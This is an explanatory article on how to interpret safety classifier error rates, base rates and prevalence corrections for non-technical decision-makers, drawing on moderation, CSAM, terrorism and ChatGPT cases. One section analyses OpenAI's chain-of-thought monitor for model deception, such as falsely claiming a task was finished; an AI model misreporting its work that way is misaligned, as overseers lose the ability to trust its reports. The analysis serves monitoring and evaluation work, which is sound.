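# Explaining imperfect safety classifier performance to non-technical decision-makers

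## What does a safety classifier do, and which numbers describe it?

A safety classifier is a program that scores an item for danger and flags it when the score is high enough. The item may be a prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, a photo on a social network or a record of an AI model's actions. AI companies and online platforms rely on these programs because no workforce could review everything that passes through their systems. All safety classifiers flag some harmless items and miss some harmful ones, and engineers use a small set of standard percentages to describe how often each mistake happens. Company executives, members of parliament and others who have to act on a classifier's performance often know its performance only through one or two of those percentages.

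### Where companies use them

Some classifiers filter what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses one to guard against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give help it would normally refuse, particularly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter with two stages. A probe that takes little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. Image generators have similar filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks the text and pictures going in, and the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks any that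 break the rules.

Online platforms use classifiers to find dangerous content in uploads. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the older technique is hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified. It misses new images because they have no fingerprint on file. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a maker of free safety software for platforms, explains that classifiers fill this gap by estimating how likely an image is to contain abuse, even if it is new. OpenAI released such a classifier in November 2026, free to organisations it approves.

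The third use, which is newer, is monitoring what an AI model does. Companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI's agents, called "dots", run all the time and work across whichever apps the owner connects. One safeguard listed in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) is a separate check before a dot acts. Such a check has to judge an action, for example sending an email, and if it is too lenient, an action that should have been stopped goes ahead.

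### From a score to a consequence

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018), a chapter for non-technical readers, describes how engineers usually build a classifier. They give a learning algorithm a large set of examples labelled, for instance, "spam" or "not spam", and the algorithm works out a function that can label new items, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Many classifiers compute a score for each item and flag it if the score is above a cut-off, called the threshold. The score looks like a probability but need not be one, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that eight in ten such items are dangerous.

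A company also has to decide what to do when its classifier flags something, and companies handle this differently. A flag in OpenAI's image generator blocks the picture. A flag from Anthropic's first-stage probe only sends the exchange to a second classifier, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms at the first stage without refusing more harmless requests. Google's Content Safety API, a tool for finding child sexual abuse material, assigns each image or video a priority for human review, according to OpenAI's advice for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*.

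The longest chain of steps after a flag can end with a report to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT. Automated tools, including classifiers, flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then read it in context, because the tools can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case up for a deeper investigation. If they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also leaves informing law enforcement to people, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

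Referrals to police can have serious consequences. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after Anthropic alerted police to a Claude chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian case that OpenAI has cited in support of its referrals. A farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

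Human review can correct only one of the classifier's two kinds of error. Reviewers can dismiss a false alarm, but they never see a dangerous conversation that the classifier fails to flag, because it doesn't enter the review queue.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a company has built a filter for dangerous conversations and wants to know how good it is. Its engineers collect 2,000 conversations that people have already labelled, 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless, and run the filter on all of them. Every conversation ends up in one of four boxes:

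| | Dangerous (1,000) | Harmless (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (955)** | 950 caught | 5 false alarms |
| **Not flagged (1,045)** | 50 misses | 995 correctly passed |

Engineers know this table as a confusion matrix, and they call the false alarms "false positives" and the misses "false negatives".

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes real examples of both errors. The Board is an independent body that examines how Meta enforces its content rules. The false alarm was an Instagram post from Brazil that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, although Meta's rules allow such pictures for medical purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how its system detects such context. Over 30 days in 2023, the change sent 2,500 pieces of content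 to human reviewers that the system would previously have removed. The miss was a Facebook post in Polish that urged transgender people to kill themselves. The post used coded language over a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, and Meta's automated systems failed to detect the meaning.

### Four percentages

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. In the test it is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. It describes how likely the filter is to catch a conversation that is dangerous. Recall is also called sensitivity, detection rate or true positive rate. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports a recall figure from the company SafetyKit, which tried out OpenAI's CSAM classifier and found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

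A single recall figure is an average, so it can hide very different levels of protection for different groups. With the CSAM classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works, how well it performs and where it falls short. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight the card's breakdown of results by race. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Out of every 1,000 abuse images in each group, it would miss about 387 of those tagged as showing Black children and between 97 and 155 for the other groups. Whether the gap is as wide in practice depends on how closely the test images resemble real ones, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge.

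The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%. For a chatbot, this is roughly how often innocent users run into a refusal. Anthropic measured refusals on 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of real traffic.

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, 950 out of 955 in the test, or 99.5%. It affects reviewers most directly, since it determines how much of their day goes on false alarms. At fal, another early user of OpenAI's CSAM classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. In its headline result, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Finding the same number with 52% as many flags makes each flag about 1.9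 times as likely to be right, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. A third early user, invideo AI, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That resembles a precision figure, but it also depends on how readily invideo AI bans people.

Accuracy is the share of all items, harmful and harmless together, that the classifier gets right. Here it is 950 plus 995 out of 2,000, or 97.25%. People also use the word loosely for any measure of quality, which causes confusion. For example, Meta says that every AI model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks" before it goes into use, but does not say which measure it means.

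The filter flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, and about 0.5% of its flags (5 out of 955) are wrong. These percentages measure different things. They are close here because the engineers put equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations into the test. In real use, where dangerous conversations are rare, the two percentages differ greatly.

### Moving the threshold

No threshold perfectly separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, because their scores overlap. A novelist's request for help with a poisoning scene may well score higher than a poisoner's carefully worded request. If the company lowers the threshold to catch the poisoner, it also catches more novelists. The middle row below repeats the test result. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures to show what the same filter might do at other thresholds.

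| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20 | 40 | 98% | 4% | 96.1% | 97% |
| As tested | 50 | 5 | 95% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 97.25% |
| Higher | 150 | 1 | 85% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 92.45% |

All three rows describe the same filter at different thresholds. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a program that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100%.

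Engineers compare classifiers without choosing a threshold by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve, called AUROC or AUC. An AUROC of 1 means some threshold separates harmful from harmless items perfectly, and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance.

### Who has to act on the numbers

Executives decide whether a classifier is good enough to launch, how many reviewers to hire and where to set the threshold. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced a threshold change when he said that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted at the start of Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). That change corresponds to moving down a row in the table, towards fewer false alarms and more misses. Smaller companies often have to make such choices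 without knowing a classifier's error rates. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that platforms buying child safety classifiers without error figures set thresholds wrongly, send reviewers to the wrong places and sometimes abandon the tools.

Regulators who have to judge whether a company's safeguard is adequate usually work from test results. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cautions in a guide to AI safety evaluations that most available measures are proxies for the risk itself. A good test score therefore does not guarantee good performance in use.

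Legislators decide whether to require or permit detection. François and colleagues say that a lack of technical information about how the tools work and where they fail has halted a number of child safety programmes in the European Union. They write as advocates of disclosure, and other disputes may have contributed, but a parliament cannot weigh the benefits of scanning against its harms without knowing how often the scanner is wrong.

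Members of the public decide whether to trust the system, as users whose conversations pass through it or as parents who rely on it. They usually have the least information on which to base that decision. Rijo noted that when OpenAI disclosed its 200-odd referrals to law enforcement, it did not say how many users or conversations they came from, or how many led to arrests or charges.

Three facts tend to get lost between the engineers' table and these readers. One is the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. The engineers set it at 50% in the test. Suppose that in real traffic 100 conversations in every million are dangerous. Recall and the false positive rate can stay the same if the conversations resemble those in the test, but precision falls so far that most flags are wrong. ROOST credits OpenAI's model card, which it calls the first published for a CSAM classifier, with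 explaining why precision can be very different on a test set and on real traffic.

Accuracy also doesn't show which error is more harmful, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as one mistake each. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that the harms differ even for email, since deleting a genuine message may do more damage than letting an unwanted one through. For a weapons filter, a miss is probably worse, because letting an attacker succeed does more harm than refusing a chemistry student.

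The company in the example also has to choose which metric to report. It could truthfully say that its filter is 99.5% precise, that it is 97.25% accurate, or that it catches 95% of dangerous conversations. A critic could reply, just as truthfully, that one dangerous conversation in twenty gets through.

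## Why are most flags often wrong when the error rate is low?

In the engineers' test, half the conversations were dangerous and 99.5% of the filter's flags were right. If the company then runs the filter on 1,000,000 real conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, only about 1.9% of its flags will be right, even though its recall is still 95% and its false positive rate is still 0.5%.

The filter catches 95 of the 100 dangerous conversations. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 5,095 flagged conversations, of which 95 are dangerous. That is about 1.9%, or one in 54.

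The table repeats the count for a million conversations at other base rates.

| Base rate | Dangerous | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test) | 500,000 | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 4,500 | 95.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 65.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

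As harmful conversations become rarer than 1 in 10, the number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every row, but the number of correct flags falls tenfold with each row. If harmful and harmless conversations are harder to tell apart in real use than in the test, precision is even lower.

### The same result from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, here the number of dangerous conversations for each harmless one:

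odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

Before the flag, the odds that a conversation is dangerous are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Recall divided by the false positive rate is 0.95 ÷ 0.005 = 190, so a dangerous conversation is 190 times as likely to set off the filter as a harmless one. Multiplying the original odds by 190 gives odds of 190 to 9,999 after the flag. As a probability, that is 190 ÷ (190 + 9,999), or 1.9% again.

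The 190 in the formula describes the classifier at its current threshold, and engineers can measure it in a laboratory. The 1 to 9,999 is the odds that a conversation is dangerous before the classifier checks it. Those odds depend on the users, so testing on a balanced set can't measure them. The test started with odds of 1 to 1, so the odds that a flag was right were 190 to 1, or 99.5%. Half of the flags are right when there is one dangerous conversation for every 190 harmless ones, and most are wrong when dangerous conversations are rarer than that.

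A flag with 1.9% precision is still strong evidence. It raises the chance that a conversation is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 54. Among the conversations the filter does not flag, about 1 in 199,000 is dangerous.

Engineers can also use the formula to decide where to put their effort. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would increase precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would increase precision to about 16%.

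### Intrusion alarms

Stefan Axelsson, a computer security researcher, seems to have been the first to work this out for automated monitoring, in a 1999 conference paper that he expanded into *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The expanded paper examines programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, which might produce 1,000,000 log records and suffer two attempted intrusions a day. He estimated that each intrusion would leave traces in about ten records, so 20 of the day's million records would be worth an alarm.

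Axelsson then calculated that even if the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, that share fell to about 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which still sounds low, only about 2% of alarms were real. He concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does, and that engineers should judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to find.

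One security officer could probably check about 100 false alarms a day, but Axelsson worried that the officer would stop checking. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before 98% of its alarms were false. He acknowledged that his base rate was also an assumption. He compared his requirement with the test results published at the time and found that several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it.

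The argument holds for any search for something rare. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (Plevris, 2024) applies it to programs that look for damage in photographs of buildings and bridges.

### The Home Office's video detector

In February 2018 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, announced software to find propaganda videos made by Islamic State, which the government calls Daesh. ASI Data Science, a London company since renamed Faculty, had built it with £600,000 of public money. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* said the tool could detect "94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy", and that if it analysed a million randomly selected videos, "only 50 would require additional human review".

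The 94% is recall. The 99.995% is the share of other videos that the tool correctly leaves alone, so its false positive rate is 0.005%, or 50 in a million. Davies reports in *The AI Tool Being Used to Eliminate Islamic State Propaganda* that ASI said at the time that the tool would wrongly flag 250 videos a day on a site with five million daily uploads.

The Home Office apparently also knew the more precise term, "false positive rate". *Lesson 01 Home Office*, a later account of the project by its developer, Faculty, reports that YouTube engineers had told officials they would consider such a tool feasible only if its false positive rate fell to 0.005%, which became the target. The press release presented that false positive rate as an "accuracy" of 99.995%.

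The campaign group medConfidential complained that nobody had been required to show that the demonstration worked beyond its test data. Faculty's account partly answers this complaint. Its staff spent several weeks downloading the first few thousand videos uploaded to the internet each hour, until they had hundreds of thousands, and the Home Office's chief scientific adviser vetted the method. This is a sensible way to estimate a false positive rate, but a rate of 0.005% leaves few errors to count, since it amounts to only 15 wrong flags in 300,000 videos.

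The announcement left out the base rate. Without it nobody could work out how many of the tool's flags would be right, and the answer varies enormously. For a site with five million uploads a day:

| Share of uploads that is propaganda | Propaganda videos a day | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 470 | 250 | about 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 47 | 250 | about 16% |
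| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | about 5 | 250 | about 2% |

This detector was very good, according to its announced figures. It was 18,800 times as likely to flag a propaganda video as to flag any other video, compared with 190 times for the filter in the running example. If propaganda made up one upload in a million, about 98% of the detector's flags would still be wrong.

The tool's flags might have been right much more often on the small sites the Home Office intended it for. Islamic State favoured such sites because they had few moderators, and techUK's *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), a case study written by Faculty, describes them as "swamped". If one upload in 1,000 on a small site were propaganda, about 95% of flags would be right.

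The false positive rate could also vary between sites. Channel 4 FactCheck, a British broadcaster's fact-checking service, noted that the published rate came from random videos, most of which look nothing like propaganda. It asked whether the tool made more mistakes on footage of the war in Syria. John Gibson of ASI said this was possible but he did not know. He added that the company had trained the model hard to avoid it. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, told FactCheck that YouTube's software had made a similar mistake the year before, when it deleted his research videos as extremist material.

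### How people read the figures

In a round-up the same day, the Home Office (2018) listed eight national outlets that had reported the announcement. Several journalists and experts then misinterpreted two percentages that had different denominators.

Business Insider's *The UK government has developed AI so powerful it can block 99.99%* applied the larger percentage to the wrong group of videos. According to the headline, the software could block 99.99% of Islamic State's videos, which would mean missing one in 10,000. At a 94% detection rate, it would miss 600 in 10,000. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *UK government says its AI can spot online extremist propaganda* (2018) made the opposite swap by citing "94% accuracy". A reader could think this meant the tool misjudged 6% of all videos, or 60,000 in a million.

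Specialists also struggled with the figures. Nawaz, a reader in text and data mining at Manchester Metropolitan University, wrote in *Online Extremism*, an article for The Conversation, that the tool correctly identified "940 out of every 100,000 IS videos" and falsely flagged five other videos "of that same sample". But 940 out of 100,000 is less than 1%, and 94% would be 94,000. The five falsely flagged videos also cannot come from a sample of Islamic State videos. They belong to a separate group of 100,000 harmless videos. In the Kent Interdisciplinary Research Centre in Cyber Security's *Expert comment* (2018), Ian McLoughlin, a professor of computing, asked whether the missing 6% were propaganda that the tool had let through or legitimate videos that it had flagged. They were propaganda, but the press release had not explained this.

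Techdirt's *UK's New 'Extremist Content' Filter Will Probably Just End Up Clogged* quotes a correct calculation by the technology site The Register, which assumed a base rate and counted the errors. If 100 of 100,000 uploads are propaganda videos, the tool catches 94, misses six and wrongly flags five other uploads. If 100 of a million uploads are propaganda, it still catches 94 but wrongly flags 50. Techdirt concluded that false alarms could far outnumber correct flags on the largest platforms. That follows only if propaganda makes up a smaller share of uploads on larger platforms. If its share stays the same, so does the proportion of flags that are correct.

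The figure of 50 caused more confusion than either percentage. The Home Office presented it as the number of videos in a million that people would need to review. FactCheck described it as the number the tool would "wrongly block". Citi FM's *UK unveils extremism blocking tool* (2018), a repost of the BBC's report, said that people would decide the cases where the software was "not sure". A block is much worse for the uploader than a moderator's review. The press release supported either reading, since it also mentioned stopping most propaganda before it reached the internet.

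The Home Office's own figure of 50 reviews per million videos was wrong, as the ministry and ASI admitted to FactCheck, because it counted only the false alarms. Moderators cannot know in advance which flags are false, so they have to review the correct ones too, and their workload therefore depends on the base rate, just as precision does. FactCheck assumed that 100 of the million videos were propaganda and arrived at 150 reviews. The tool would miss six of those 100, so the correct figure is 144, nearly three times the Home Office's.

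The official documents did not include the admission. The UK government's *National Security Capability Review*, published in March 2018, repeated that only 50 in a million would need review. The original press release still contained the sentence, uncorrected, in February 2026. Faculty's 2022 case study correctly calls the 99.995% a "true negative rate", but says the tool would flag only about 250 of five million uploads for review. If 1 in 10,000 uploads were propaganda, it would flag about 720 of them.

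These errors mattered because ministers were considering whether to make the tool compulsory. Amber Rudd, then Home Secretary, told the BBC that she would not rule out legislation. According to the case study, the major video platforms eventually built their own detectors, law enforcement became the main user of Faculty's, and the company extended its tool to al-Qaeda material. Faculty adds in its other account that the Home Office offered the tool free to smaller platforms. Faculty does not report in either account how many of them adopted it or what share of the tool's flags were correct.

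### When low precision is acceptable

Faculty reasonably responds that even if most flags are wrong, 250 false alarms a day on a site as large as YouTube are few enough for one moderator to check. McLoughlin similarly argued in 2018 that a false alarm only gives a reviewer extra work, whereas a miss lets something dangerous through.

The running example supports them up to a point. If reading a conversation takes five minutes, reviewing the 5,095 flagged conversations takes about 425 hours and finds 95 dangerous ones. Reading all million conversations would take more than 83,000 hours and find only five more. For a company that wants to find those 95, the filter is well worth using even though 98% of its flags are wrong.

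The first check on flagged conversations can be automated. Suppose the company in the example added a second classifier, as Anthropic does, and it caught 90% of the dangerous conversations that reached it and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 86 dangerous and 50 harmless conversations, raising precision from 1.9% to about 63%, but about nine more dangerous conversations would be missed. The 1% is also harder to achieve than it would be on ordinary traffic, because the first classifier has already wrongly flagged every harmless conversation that reaches the second. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore probably be too optimistic.

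Even an easy check needs someone to do it. The small platforms the Home Office hoped to help were already short of moderators. In remarks quoted by Techdirt, Jim Killock, director of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, doubted that a small company could handle appeals against wrongful removals, and thought the government should review the mistakes itself. Axelsson's concern about attention applies to larger companies too, since a reviewer in the running example would read about 53 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

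If the company skips the check and lets the filter refuse requests by itself, the 5,000 false alarms become refusals of harmless requests. Whether stopping 95 dangerous conversations justifies those refusals depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which precision does not measure.

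## Can the number of flags show how common a harm is?

In the running example, 100 of every million conversations are dangerous, but the filter flags about 5,095. An executive who saw the number of flags on a dashboard could easily report 5,000 dangerous conversations. The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether the harm is becoming more common. If dangerous conversations doubled to 200, flags would rise by less than 2%, to about 5,190. If the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, perhaps because more users had started writing crime fiction, flags would rise by about 20% even if the number of dangerous conversations stayed the same.

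Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use a screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the share of people who test positive is "a bad estimate" of the share who are ill, and gave a correction that is still standard.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Some flags fall on harmful items and the rest on harmless ones, so:

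flagged share = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving this for the base rate gives the correction:

base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the running example, the flagged share is 0.51%, or 0.50945% before rounding. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.5% leaves 0.00945%. Dividing that by 94.5% (the recall of 95% minus the false positive rate of 0.5%) gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which is the harm's true prevalence in the example.

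This estimate is correct only because the false positive rate is exactly right. If the true rate were 0.4%, the same flags would imply that about 1 conversation in 860 was dangerous, nearly twelve times as many. If it were 0.51%, the formula would give a negative number. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of positives. An error in recall changes the estimate much less here. If recall were 85%, the estimate would be about 1 in 8,900.

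The engineers' test can't distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.4% from one of 0.5%. The engineers counted five false alarms among 1,000 harmless conversations, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%. Over that range, the corrected base rate falls from about 1 in 270 to below zero, which is impossible.

The correction can be just as unreliable in medicine. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, the data hardly narrow down the true rate. One more false positive among those 32 people would have made the estimate negative.

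Researchers have recently begun applying the formula to AI models that grade other models' answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. They have to assume that the grader makes errors at the same rate on new material as on the material people labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments and describes equal error rates as "a plausible but untested assumption" for the pairs in which humans wrote both comments.

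This matters little when the harm is common. If 1 conversation in 10 were dangerous, mistaking a false positive rate of 0.5% for 0.4% would raise the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%.

### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and another 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent, although the second figure also includes implicit signs.

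OpenAI called these conversations "extremely rare", said that small differences in measurement could significantly change the numbers, and cautioned that its estimates "may change materially". In a footnote, it compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where false alarms can outnumber correct detections. But it did not publish its detector's recall or false positive rate, or say whether it had corrected the percentages for the detector's errors.

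When the share is this small, those missing figures could change the answer greatly. Suppose that 0.15% was the share of users the detector flagged, that it caught 90% of real cases, and that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. With no false alarms, about 1.3 million users a week would actually have shown these signs. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the number would be about 445,000, and with 0.14%, about 89,000. If the detector missed more than 10% of real cases, all three numbers would be higher. OpenAI may have had people check the flags, though it did not say so. That would make its estimate much more reliable than this example suggests.

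The false alarm rate is higher for users than for conversations, because each user has several conversations that the detector could wrongly flag. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, then in a week it would wrongly flag about 0.15% of users who had 15 conversations.

Journalists turned the percentages into numbers of people. Moore, writing for the British radio station LBC, reported that "a staggering 1.2million people a week" discuss taking their own lives with ChatGPT, and attributed this to OpenAI. Dawn ran the headline *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent", omitting OpenAI's word "potential". MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that republished the BBC's report, gave 0.07% as the share showing signs of "mania,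 psychosis or suicidal thoughts". OpenAI's 0.07% figure did not include suicidal thoughts, for which it had published a separate figure about twice as large.

Taking 0.15% of 800 million users correctly gives 1.2 million, which helps readers who would otherwise dismiss 0.15% as negligible. Critics quoted by MyJoyOnline similarly said that even a small percentage may amount to hundreds of thousands of people. But the 1.2 million is an estimate of how many users had conversations flagged by a detector with unpublished error rates, even though it looks like a count of people affected.

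The number has since grown without a new measurement. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* multiplied the same 0.15% by 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. The extra 150,000 people come entirely from ChatGPT's growth, although OpenAI had said that the share might also change as users' behaviour changed. OpenAI's follow-up from May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, describes new safeguards and test results but gives no new estimate of how common these conversations are.

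In its October announcement, OpenAI also reported a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which automated graders found that the new model behaved as intended 91% of the time. The other 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to conclude that ChatGPT mishandles 108,000 suicidal users a week, because OpenAI had chosen conversations that its models were likely to handle badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on its new mental health tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

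### Deception flags in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI published more about a monitor it uses to detect deception by its models. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the monitor checks it for signs that the answer misrepresents what the model thought or did, for example by claiming to have finished a task that it had not. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, the older model, and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

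It is tempting to multiply the flagged share by precision, to remove the false alarms, and divide by recall, to add back the misses. For gpt-5-thinking that gives 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%. The calculation works only if precision is the same in real use as on the internal dataset. Precision depends on the base rate, and OpenAI did not say what share of its dataset was deceptive. It did not publish a false positive rate either, but one can work it out from precision and recall for any assumed share, and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction:

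| Assumed share of the dataset that is deceptive | Implied false positive rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 19.7% | impossible | impossible |

A monitor with a false positive rate of 19.7% would flag about a fifth of all responses even if none were deceptive, but this one flagged far fewer. So either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or the monitor has a lower false positive rate in real use than it did on the dataset. The second is quite possible, since developers often fill such datasets with hard cases. Either way, we can't tell from the published figures whether gpt-5-thinking deceives users in 2% of responses or in 0.2%.

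The flags are more informative about the difference between the two models. In each possible row, o3's rate is a little over three percentage points higher than the other model's. The number of flags fell by 56%, while the corrected rates fell by 61% to 95%. The flags may therefore understate the improvement, because false alarms that occur at the same rate for both models make the models look more alike than they are.

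This comparison assumes that the monitor is equally accurate on both models' outputs. A similar assumption failed in an experiment in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

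A reversal that large seems unlikely for GPT-5. If the false positive rate were 1% for both models, the monitor's recall would have to fall from 84% on o3 to about 25% on gpt-5-thinking for the two to be equally deceptive. OpenAI's other tests also favour the newer model. In a test with broken browsing tools, for instance, OpenAI classified 11% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. The tests were artificial, and OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar situations, but the results make it more likely that the fall in flags reflects a real fall in deception.

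Even a perfectly accurate count would need careful interpretation, because OpenAI's definition of deception includes minor cases. In the one category where gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, it omitted citations that its instructions required, and in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

### Labelling a random sample

A company can avoid the classifier's errors by drawing conversations at random, flagged or not, and having people label them. The share labeled dangerous estimates the base rate. Facebook bases its prevalence figures on samples of this kind. The method is cheap when the harm is common but very expensive when it is rare, because people must then label many more conversations to find enough harmful ones for a precise estimate.

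With 25 harmful items, the margin of error is roughly 40% either way. The table shows how many conversations reviewers would have to read, at five minutes each, to expect a margin of about that size.

| Base rate | Conversations to label | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 225 | 19 hours |
| 1 in 100 | about 2,500 | 210 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 25,000 | 2,100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 250,000 | 21,000 hours |

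The work in the last row would take one person more than ten years. A smaller sample could easily mislead. If the company labelled 10,000 conversations, there would be a 37% chance that none of them were dangerous.

Correcting the flag count takes even more labelling at this base rate. The engineers would need to label about 14 million harmless conversations to measure the false positive rate precisely enough to match the margin of error in the last row.

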